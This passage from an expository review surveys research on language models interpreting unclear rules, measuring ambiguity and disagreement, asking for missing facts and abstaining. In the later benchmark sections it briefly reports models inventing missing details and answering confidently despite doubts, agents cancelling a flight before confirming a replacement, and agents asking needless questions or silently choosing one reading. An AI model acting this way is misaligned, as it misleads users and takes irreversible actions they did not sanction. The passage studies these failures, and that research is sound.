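The researchers then tried to predict these scores with language models. When a model rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, its ratings were only weakly related to how much people disagreed. Dong and colleagues suggest that such ratings respond to how vague a policy sounds. Asking the model to imagine situations in which people with different views might disagree did not solve the problem. The researchers got better results by having a model play 30 different stakeholders, such as an administrator or a student activist, and apply each policy to concrete cases.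 The resulting ranking of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, but this result comes from only one subject area.

They also constructed 20 policies, loosely based on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, so that the vague-sounding ones would cause little disagreement and the decisive-sounding ones would cause a lot. The direct ratings put the policies in almost the reverse of the intended order. This shows that a model can confidently mark the wrong rules as unclear when it judges them by their tone. It does not show how often the tone of real rules is misleading, because these policies were designed to mislead and the raters were simulated.

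Even a perfect score of this kind would describe a policy as a whole. The score for a single case, before averaging, is more useful to the warden. Like the officials' recorded votes on the bicycle, that score alone does not show whether the raters firmly disagree or are each undecided. Dong and colleagues give a formula that distinguishes these two possibilities.

### Which bets end in dispute

Prediction markets offer a much larger set of disputed rules. On Polymarket, another such site, each bet comes with written rules for deciding who has won. If traders challenge a proposed outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA may vote on it. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked whether models could tell from a bet's rules alone that it would be disputed. They showed four models 12 examples, then tested them on 549 disputed bets and 549 others.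 Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57 per cent, but it flagged only about a third of the disputed bets. GPT-4o was right only 40 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, and that the wording of the rules matters little. Missing facts do explain some disputes, but in their best-known example the wording was at fault. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Photographs showed clearly what he wore, but traders disagreed about whether it was a suit, and the vote went to "No". The wording would have caused no trouble if he had worn either a traditional suit and tie or his usual military-style clothes, so a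 model reading the rules in advance would have had to imagine an outfit like this one to notice the problem.

Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, had more success using only the wording of the rules. They had GPT-4.1 grade the rules of 10,000 bets from Polymarket and Kalshi for ten possible flaws, on a scale from 0 to 3. They then trained a statistical model on records of real disputes to learn which flaws predicted a dispute. Given one disputed bet and one undisputed bet, the system picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The best predictors were a vaguely defined question, doubt about which person or organisation counted, and the lack of a named source for settling the bet.

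The wording therefore carries some information about future disputes, at least for a system that has learned from thousands of past ones. Predicting disputes this way is a different skill from noticing an unclear term unaided, because the language model only graded the flaws, and the records of disputes determined how much each grade should count. Hall and Paschal also left out disputes that were merely premature, which Wen and colleagues do not mention doing, and this may have made Hall and Paschal's task easier. Hall and Paschal acknowledge that GPT-4.1 might already have known about some of the disputes. Events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, in which case better wording would prevent fewer disputes than the figures suggest.

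### Ambiguity collapse

Ambiguity collapse, in which a model presents one legitimate reading as the only one, would produce results like the one in *Gonzales*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues are mainly concerned with what people lose when this happens, and some of these losses affect how people think. For example, researchers who sort interview material into themes often in effect abstain on awkward passages by putting them under "miscellaneous". They argue about these passages later, which can improve the themes. If a model immediately assigns every passage to a theme, the researchers have no occasion for that argument.

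Other losses affect the answer itself. If an employer asks a hiring tool for "qualified" candidates, the shortlist depends on how the tool interprets "qualified", and the employer may mistake the list for a neutral ranking. Different models also apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech", so a platform adopts a definition when it chooses a model, perhaps without knowing it. The last group of losses builds up across society. If researchers use a model's labels as the correct answers in a new dataset, later models will learn that model's interpretation as the standard one.

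Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic". They support it with examples and other people's research, and do not measure how often models reduce an ambiguous term to a single meaning or how much harm results. Some of their claims also depend on ambiguity being useful, such as the claim that fixing a term's meaning can break up a coalition that its vagueness held together. Dong and colleagues looked for a related effect in four online public consultations and found no reliable sign that more ambiguous proposals won broader support across opposing groups. In a separate experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements, and ambiguity did not win over opponents. This evidence comes from members of the public and relies on simulated raters to measure ambiguity, so it may not apply to politicians negotiating a law.

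Scher's results suggest that collapse can take two forms. In *Gonzales*, everyone who asked GPT-4 Turbo would have received the same reading, without learning that judges disagreed. In *Buero*, the reading depended on how the question was worded. An Amazon worker and an Amazon manager could each have asked once, in slightly different words, and received opposite answers, both stated with complete confidence.

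## Using disagreement among interpretations to detect unclear rules

If the Amazon worker and the manager had compared their answers, they would have found that the model could produce either reading of the statute. Several methods automate this comparison by collecting many answers to one question and treating disagreement as a warning that the rule may be unclear. The cause of the disagreement is hard to identify, because answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the rule.

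### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known of these methods. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) built on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. The method is meant to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked the same question twice might name the correct target of the drug sotorasib the first time and a wrong one the second. The method has three steps.

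1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one answer.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the totals: *SE* = −Σ *p*(group) log₂ *p*(group).

If a user cannot see the model's probabilities, counting the answers in each group works about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a version that ignores meaning. Grouping can still separate answers that are compatible. A model that answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice looked uncertain, because the year does not imply the date. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives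 a similar example, in which "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" count as rival answers even though both may be true.

When the warden's answer is just "allowed" or "forbidden", there is nothing to group, and the formula becomes the two-way entropy used for the ten readers and the car. Asking for reasons and grouping those would not help much, because ten answers might all forbid the bicycle on different grounds, and the entropy would be high even though the verdict never changed.

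A more serious problem is that repeated runs of the same prompt may not produce a second reading of "vehicle". Ten such runs differ only by chance, so they test whether the model's answer is stable. To detect an unclear rule, someone has to vary the interpreter or the interpretation. *CLAIM* (2026) varies the interpreter. It groups the answers of several models by meaning and uses the entropy of the groups to decide whether to ask the user for clarification.

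### Questions with more than one right answer

Researchers usually test semantic entropy on questions that have one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that current uncertainty measures do well on such questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones.

For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions and tested models on them. In each set, one question had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked the context needed to answer it. Measured uncertainty was misleadingly high for the second type and misleadingly low for the third. A model that knows several acceptable answers spreads its probability among them, which looks the same as not knowing the answer. Four equally likely answers, for example, give an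 entropy of 2 bits. When the question was ambiguous, the models usually picked one interpretation and stuck to it, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for questions they got wrong. They almost never asked what the user meant.

Semantic entropy scored 0.589 at ranking good answers above bad ones on the single-answer questions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Its score fell to 0.429 on the questions with several answers, and to 0.444 on a mix of ambiguous and single-answer questions. A smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same kind of decline with other measures.

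A warden that escalates when its repeated answers disagree could therefore miss the bicycle, if the model chooses the same reading every time. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) measured how well semantic entropy identifies ambiguity. Given one ambiguous and one unambiguous question, it picked out the ambiguous one 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", it did no better than guessing.

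A classifier that used the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) reached 73 per cent on the ambiguous questions but at most 60 per cent on the yes-or-no ones. These results, from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that a model's activations can contain some information about ambiguity that its answers do not reveal.

### Twelve ways to read a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Luxi He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues, gets varied answers by changing how one model is told to interpret a rule. The researchers gave the model a rule and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's response complied with the rule. They repeated this with 12 different instructions for reading the rule, most of them based on canons of construction, the rules of thumb that American lawyers use to interpret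 statutes. Five of them might work as follows in the park example.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Possible result for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Use the plain, dictionary sense of the words and do not guess at a purpose | Forbidden, if the dictionary calls any means of transport a vehicle |
| Broad | Serve the purpose of the rule, even against its literal text | Allowed, if the town wanted quiet |
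| General terms | Give general words their full breadth | Forbidden |
| Omitted case | Do not stretch the rule to situations it does not address | Allowed |
| Negative implication | Treat any list in the rule as complete | No guidance, since the rule has no list |

He and colleagues call a strategy reasonable if it relies on the text, has some legal or practical support, and leads to coherent reasoning. They measure disagreement by the entropy of the 12 verdicts. A split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41 bits, 9 to 3 gives 0.81, and 8 to 4 gives 0.92. When they collected highly contested conversations for an attempt to rewrite the rules, they set the minimum at 0.9 bits, so the split had to be 8 to 4 or closer.

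Twelve verdicts contain less information than twelve independent votes would. The researchers found that three or four strategies captured most of the disagreement about a rule, and adding more contributed almost nothing. Strategies that give no guidance may also hide a split. Suppose only four strategies are relevant to the bicycle and they divide evenly, while the other eight leave the model with its default answer, "forbidden". The result is 10 to 2, or 0.65 bits, instead of an even split.

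The method can also flag cases that earlier decisions have already settled, because the prompts contained the rule, the strategy and the conversation, but no earlier decisions. For example, the 12 interpreters might disagree about whether bicycles are vehicles even if the town's court had already ruled that they are.

### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues also measured disagreement among different models. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and drew 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Five open models judged every response against every rule, without any interpretive strategy. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One required responses to "indicate a desire solely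 for humanity's benefit", and the other required them to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment.

Even when a rule is clear, one of the five models can often disagree with the others by mistake. If each model independently errs 13 per cent of the time, at least one will disagree in about half of the conversations (1 − 0.87⁵ is 0.50). Careless errors could therefore account for much of the disagreement on some of the 20 rules. They are a less likely explanation for the two rules with the most disagreement, since each model would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time.

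The equality rule shows that the two ways of building an interpreter panel can give very different results. The five models disagreed about it more than about almost any other rule, but a single model's judgments hardly varied across the 12 strategies. Its entropy across strategies peaked at 0.029 bits, the lowest peak of all 56 rules. One possible explanation is that most of the conversations had nothing to do with equality. A recipe for soup neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, and each model may have consistently passed or failed such responses, whatever strategy it received. If so, the rule is unclear about responses unrelated to equality, and only the panel of different models revealed this.

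None of the five rules with the most disagreement between models was among the five with the most disagreement between strategies. An organisation that measures only one kind of disagreement will probably miss rules that the other would flag.

The researchers then tested each of the 12 strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the panel most and giving all five models the same strategy each time. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when the models received no strategy. Part of the reduction with strategies may come from choosing the rules with the most disagreement under the plain prompt, since almost any other prompt had a good chance of producing less. The effect also varied by rule. Most strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one strategy reduced existing disagreement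 by more than it increased disagreement where the models had previously agreed.

Less disagreement does not always mean that the rule has become clearer. If the town hall chooses a strategy and announces it, the strategy becomes part of the town's law and may settle the bicycle case. But if an engineer adds the same strategy to the warden's prompt to make its answers more consistent, nobody with authority has settled the case, and the town hall will stop receiving cases it ought to decide.

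### Separating doubt about the reading from other doubt

A split verdict can arise because two readings conflict, or because the model is unsure under any reading. If the model's probabilities are available, one can separate these two sources:

total entropy = average entropy within each reading + entropy due to the choice of reading.

Suppose there are two equally plausible readings of "vehicle". Under reading A the model is 95 per cent sure that the bicycle is forbidden, and under reading B it is 95 per cent sure that it is allowed. The probability of "forbidden", averaged over the readings, is 50 per cent, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy within each reading is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from uncertainty about which reading is correct.

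| Situation | "Forbidden" under A | "Forbidden" under B | Total | Within readings | From the choice of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The readings conflict | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Doubt under both readings | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The readings agree | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Two near-ties | 51% | 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Almost 0 |

The second row could describe the report of "something with wheels". Choosing a reading would not help there, and the warden should ask the witness. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that Hou and colleagues (2024) apply a similar decomposition to ordinary questions, using several clarified versions of each one.

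The last row shows a weakness in counting verdicts. One interpreter leans very slightly towards "forbidden" and the other towards "allowed". If each reports only its more likely answer, they split evenly, and He and colleagues' measure gives a full bit of disagreement, even though the choice of reading has barely changed the model's probabilities. The researchers prompted each model on their panel for a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the entropy formula does not use it.

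The decomposition works best for ambiguity, where the readings are separate and someone can list them. A vague word may leave the bicycle's status uncertain under every listed reading. All of that uncertainty is then counted as "within readings", together with uncertainty from the model's ignorance and any missing facts. The result also depends on how much weight each reading gets. If reading A is nine times as plausible as reading B, the uncertainty from the choice of reading falls from 0.71 to about 0.30 bits. Giving twelve strategies one vote each is also a choice of weights, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the strategies ad hoc.

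### Variety that has nothing to do with the rule

Disagreement between interpreters is informative only if each interpreter would give the same answer when the question is reworded. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this consistency with 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a car insurance policy that covers "accessories" applies to a damaged GPS navigation system. They put each scenario to 15 models in nine formats. Some formats reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some labelled the options A and B, and others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same judgment in all nine formats.

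GPT-4 was among the steadier models, but in 70 of the 138 scenarios it changed its judgment in at least two of the nine formats. A 7–2 split has an entropy of 0.76 bits, nearly as much as a 9–3 split among the 12 interpreters. So in about half of the scenarios, changing the question's format alone produced as much disagreement as a seriously contested rule might. Some of the formats could confuse anyone, such as asking whether they disagree that a policyholder is *not* covered. But even without the four most troublesome formats, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

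Other models' answers varied too little to be useful. One small Llama model judged that the insurance covered the loss in all 138 scenarios, and a larger one judged that it never did. A panel of these two would show 1 bit of disagreement on every case, however clear the policy was.

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) had already tested whether models were sensitive to wording. As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's work. The answers varied considerably with the wording, across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output. Purushothama and colleagues kept the content of each question as constant as they could, because machine-written paraphrases sometimes change more than the phrasing. *Large Language Models for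 Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) found that very subtle changes to a prompt could reverse a chatbot's reading of a legal term, and recommends using several models and several prompts.

The temperature setting is another source of false variety. Suppose a model gives "forbidden" a probability of 90 per cent, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. Doubling the temperature lowers the probability to 75 per cent and raises the entropy to 0.81 bits, the same as a 9–3 split, although neither the rule nor the case has changed. He and colleagues avoided this problem in their panel by taking each model's most probable output.

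A designer can treat format like other sources of unwanted doubt, by asking for each reading in several formats and counting the variation between formats as doubt within a reading. If reading A gives "forbidden" in eight of nine formats and reading B gives "allowed" in eight of nine, the total doubt is still 1 bit, but only about half of it comes from the choice of reading.

Better models also reduce the problem. Purushothama and colleagues mostly tested small models with little training beyond the basic stages. They report that in a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes of format when it reasoned before answering. Its judgments still correlated poorly with people's.

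### Agreement on contested cases

An interpreter panel can also miss an unclear rule because its members all read rules the same way. Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy does not catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Using several models helps only if their habits differ. The five-model panel used by He and colleagues drew on only three model families, with two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one Llama, and all five models tended to read rules broadly. If every model on a panel treats "vehicle" as covering anything that carries a person, the panel will agree that bicycles are forbidden and won't reveal that a narrower reading is possible.

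Prompting for different strategies offers some protection against missing an unclear rule, because it makes the model try readings it would not choose by default. One example is the rule that requires responses to "minimize existential risks for humanity". Where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, the models' default answers overwhelmingly followed the broad one, so a panel of models prompted without strategies might have disagreed little. When the researchers made a single model switch between strategies, this rule produced more disagreement than any other, at 0.536 bits.

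There is little evidence on whether the cases that divide an interpreter panel also divide people. Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers with about 30 human judgments for each insurance scenario. GPT-4 matched people best when asked a plain yes-or-no question, and its probabilities explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. But its answer was far from people's in one scenario, where a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

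That comparison concerns one model's probabilities, not disagreement among a panel. He and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same conversations, so we can't tell from their results whether a 6–6 split among strategies predicts a dispute among human readers. The closest test is probably Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which disagreements among simulated stakeholders matched people's disagreements only moderately, and only in ranking whole policies. A warden has to rank individual cases, which may be harder.

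## Tests of asking for missing facts and withholding a decision

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show what an official has to establish before ruling on a claim for unemployment benefits. A worker in Colorado quits within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour and applies for benefits. The employer says the cut is permanent and blames its budget. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. The state's guidance requires that the worker objected to the cut and that the cut was unreasonable.

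The file doesn't show whether the worker objected, but one question to the worker would probably settle that. Under the guidance, officials deciding whether the cut was unreasonable should consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, and whether colleagues in similar jobs accepted the new rate. The employer could supply those facts, but even with every fact in the file, someone would still have to judge whether a cut of 29 per cent was unreasonable. As with the report of "something with wheels", the question about the missing fact should come first, because if the worker accepted the new rate, the claim fails and nobody needs to decide what "unreasonable" means.

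### Deciding without the facts

The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave Afane and colleagues access to its internal guide for training officials. They wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law and withheld critical facts from 56 per cent of them, making "inconclusive" the correct response to those questions. Every AI system received the same statutes and guidance. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

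| System and prompt | Complete cases | Facts missing | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 84 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 3, standard | 90 | 15 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 85 | 30 | 54 |
| NotebookLM, standard | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90 | 44 | 64 |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 88 | 65 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 68 | 90 | 80 |
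| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checklist method | 89 | 89 | 89 |

With the standard prompt, the four systems recognised an average of 15 per cent of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The systems recognised incomplete cases more often when more facts were missing. GPT-5.2 withheld a decision in 70 per cent of the cases that lacked four facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in 7 per cent of the cases that lacked one.

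The wording of the prompt may explain part of this result. It asked for a "clear determination" and never mentioned "inconclusive" as a possible answer. The detailed instructions did mention it, and all three models that received them became much better at recognising incomplete cases. However, GPT-5.2 also began to withhold decisions in complete cases, so its accuracy on them fell by 17 points. Gemini 3 lost two points on complete cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained six.

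Afane and colleagues also tried five established prompting techniques on GPT-5.2, such as having it reason step by step or several copies debate the answer. When they added an instruction to look for gaps, the model recognised 84 to 96 per cent of the incomplete cases but got only 50 to 74 per cent of the complete ones right.

### The checklist method

Their own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes a model look for gaps before it may decide. It works as follows.

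1. The system retrieves the relevant passages of the statutes and the guide, word for word.
2. A first model turns them into a checklist of statutory requirements, further considerations and principles from case law. It does not assess the claim.
3. A second model compares each item with the facts. It marks the item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it "unaddressed". An unaddressed item is a critical gap if a statute or precedent requires it, or if it could change the outcome.
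4. A third model reviews the first two models' work and can overturn their assessments.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that an official should look for.

The models must accept stated facts unless another stated fact contradicts them, and may not treat silence as a "no". A disagreement between the worker and the employer about something decisive counts as a gap. In the pay-cut case, the second model should mark the worker's objection as unaddressed and critical.

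The method was right in 93 per cent of cases where the worker was eligible and 90 per cent where the worker was ineligible. On incomplete cases it scored between 83 and 100 per cent, depending on how many facts were missing. Dividing the work among three models seems to matter, because overall accuracy fell to 78 per cent when one model did all three jobs. When the researchers merged the reviewer with the second model, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89 to 70 per cent. The even balance between accuracy on complete and incomplete cases also depends on the underlying model. With the same checklist, GPT-5.2 was more cautious and Gemini 3 decided more readily.

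Anyone who copies the method should probably add a third mark, "failed", to "satisfied" and "unaddressed". For example, if the worker accepted the lower wage, the requirement of an objection has failed, and the claim should clearly be denied. The high score on ineligible cases suggests that the models usually handled such failures correctly without the third mark.

Afane and colleagues cite another study in which officials sought more facts in 87 per cent of real claims, and infer that the checklist's advantage would be even larger in practice. That holds against the standard prompts, but not against GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions, which would be right about 87 per cent of the time with that mix of cases (0.87 × 90 + 0.13 × 68), compared with 89 per cent for the checklist. A system that answered "inconclusive" to everything would also score 87 per cent, so an agency should measure accuracy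 separately for cases that need more facts and cases that can be decided.

The checklist is used to find missing facts, not to test whether the rule is clear. Afane and colleagues draw this distinction and present their work as a complement to research on ambiguous rules. Once the file covers every factor in the guidance, the system decides whether the pay cut was unreasonable. A park warden with a checklist would find nothing missing from the report of a bicycle and would decide the case, even if the rule was unclear about bicycles. The researchers also removed facts entirely from finished cases, whereas real files contain vague and disputed facts.

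### Turning a rule's conditions into questions

Well before the current chatbots, researchers studied how a system could read a rule and work out what to ask. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task and a dataset for it, ShARC. In the paper's main example, someone who works for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule requires payment for the first 52 weeks abroad, so the system should ask, "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?"

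The dataset is based on 948 passages of official rules on subjects such as benefits and traffic law. For each passage, a person played the assistant and asked follow-up questions, and a program answered yes or no at random. Other people then filled in the branches that the random answers skipped, which produced a tree of possible conversations. At each of about 32,000 points in these trees, a system has to answer yes or no, ask the next question, or report that the passage is irrelevant. People chose correctly between yes, no and a further question 93.9 per cent of the time.

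The 2018 systems did reasonably well when the task needed no background knowledge and poorly when it did. Zhong and Zettlemoyer (2019) described a better system in *E3*. It extracted the conditions from a passage, checked which ones the conversation had already answered, and reworded the rest as questions, which is close to the checklist method.

Every relevant conversation in ShARC ends in yes or no, and every follow-up question takes a yes-or-no answer. If the person in Canada has spent alternate months there for two years, the question "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?" has no obvious answer, because the rule may not settle how to count the weeks. A yes-or-no question leaves the applicant to resolve that doubt, though the applicant has no authority to do so and may not notice it. Similarly, a system that asked the Colorado worker whether the pay cut was unreasonable would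 get an answer it could not rely on.

### Picking the missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) distinguished solving a problem from knowing what to ask about it. Their benchmark, *QuestBench*, uses problems that have only one reading but lack a value needed to solve them. For example, if the model has to say how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, it should ask how many she had at the start. Most of the problems lack exactly one such value, and the model picks the question from a list.

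The best models chose the right question for over 90 per cent of school arithmetic problems, but the best score was only 50 per cent on logic puzzles and 47 per cent on planning problems, which involved stacking blocks. Models struggled to choose the right question even for problems they could otherwise solve. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its score for choosing the question hardly changed. The same restriction raised scores on the planning problems, but the best model still reached only 54 per cent.

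Models also rarely indicated that a problem lacked information. About 42 per cent of the planning problems in one test were incomplete, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered "not sure" less than 5 per cent of the time. The ability to tell whether something was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to tell what was missing (0.09 to 0.29).

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *LexPilot*, using 432 Chinese civil judgments. They turned each judgment into two consultations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one without the facts on which the dispute depended. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, with an F1 score of 0.72 at telling the two versions apart. When it had to ask for more information, it asked at least one relevant, answerable question within two rounds in 74 per cent of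 cases. As in *QuestBench*, a model that was good at one skill was not always good at the other. A small legal model, LegalOne-8B, beat all five open general-purpose models at noticing missing facts but did worse than four of them at asking for them.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how well the models predicted the court's verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | No questions | Questions that recovered the facts | Questions that missed them | Complete file |
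|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

All three models did worse after asking a poorly chosen question than after asking none. A language model played the clients, who cooperated and answered accurately, so asking questions would probably help less in real consultations.

### Choosing the question that best divides the outcomes

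Several recent systems choose a question by calculating how much its answer should reduce their uncertainty. The expected information gain of a question is

gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer,

where the average weights each possible answer by its probability. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses this calculation to decide which symptom or condition to ask a patient about next.

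Suppose the thing with wheels in the park was a car with probability one half, and a pram or a suitcase with probability one quarter each. Only the car breaks the rule, so the entropy of the verdict is 1 bit. Asking "Did it have an engine?" settles the verdict and so gains 1 bit. Asking "Was there a baby in it?" gains only 0.31 bits, because a "no" leaves both the car and the suitcase possible. If the warden measured uncertainty about the object instead of the verdict, the baby question would look much better, gaining 0.81 bits compared with 1 bit for the engine question. A system that has to apply a rule should therefore measure how much a question reduces uncertainty about the verdict.

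Other systems vary the calculation. *CLAIM* simulates an answer to each candidate question and measures how far several models' responses then converge. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses information gain as a reward to train the model to ask informative questions. *InfoGatherer* (2026) distinguishes evidence too vague to favour one answer from evidence that supports competing answers, and first asks questions to reduce the vagueness. It stops when one answer is probable enough, and abstains if it runs out of turns.

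The calculation might also help to identify an unclear rule. If the warden already knows that the object was a bicycle, asking the witness more questions has no expected gain, yet the verdict is still uncertain. This suggests that the doubt is about the rule, or the model's knowledge of it, rather than the facts. The method would work only if the model's estimates were good, since a model can easily overestimate how much an irrelevant detail would affect the verdict.

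### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

When nobody can supply the missing fact, the remaining option is to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models do this in *AbstentionBench*, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

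Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the models reason for longer, they answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but they generally abstained as often as before or less. The models' reasoning often included doubts, yet they then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. The researchers suspect that training rewards definite answers. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model to do so.

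Later work has compared how often models notice missing information with how often they abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on questions with missing premises. Afterwards, it recognised that information was missing in 77.8 per cent of incomplete questions but abstained in only 63.6 per cent. They then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. With this training, the models abstained in nearly every case where they had noticed missing information.

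*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that small and medium-sized reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing from an underspecified task. The models then kept reasoning, and they abstained less reliably than people did. Training that penalised this extra reasoning improved abstention and shortened the reasoning by 44 per cent.

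### Results from 2026 models

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain, but less in whether they abstain when they should. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. Each model answered every question three times with the correct answer listed and three times with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer listed, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2 per cent of the time and another OpenAI model, ChatGPT Astra, 63 per cent. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as an error when the correct answer is listed, but a model that does not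 know the answer to a specialised question may be right to abstain.

A model that can take actions also has to abstain early enough. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, such as booking travel, where one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop or ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. A model that always acted, or always refused, would have scored zero. Some models cancelled a flight before finding that they could not book the replacement, and only then reported the problem.

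Prompting a model to ask more questions does not necessarily make it ask at better times. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-analysis agents that were free to ask questions also asked needless ones about fully specified tasks. When the prompt discouraged questions, the agents often chose one interpretation of an ambiguous task without telling the user.

### Whom to ask

Most of these tests let the model question only one person, usually the user. In practice, the model may be able to choose whom to ask, and different people can resolve different kinds of doubt.

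| Whom to ask | Doubt they can remove | Question in the pay-cut case |
|---|---|---|
| The person concerned | Facts they know, and what they meant by their own request | "Did you object to the new rate?" |
| The operator, who runs the system | Facts in its records, earlier rulings, and what the model may decide alone | "Has the department ruled on a similar cut?" |
| The rule's author, or an official with authority to interpret it | Which meaning an ambiguous term has, and where a vague one stops | "Is a cut of this size unreasonable?" |

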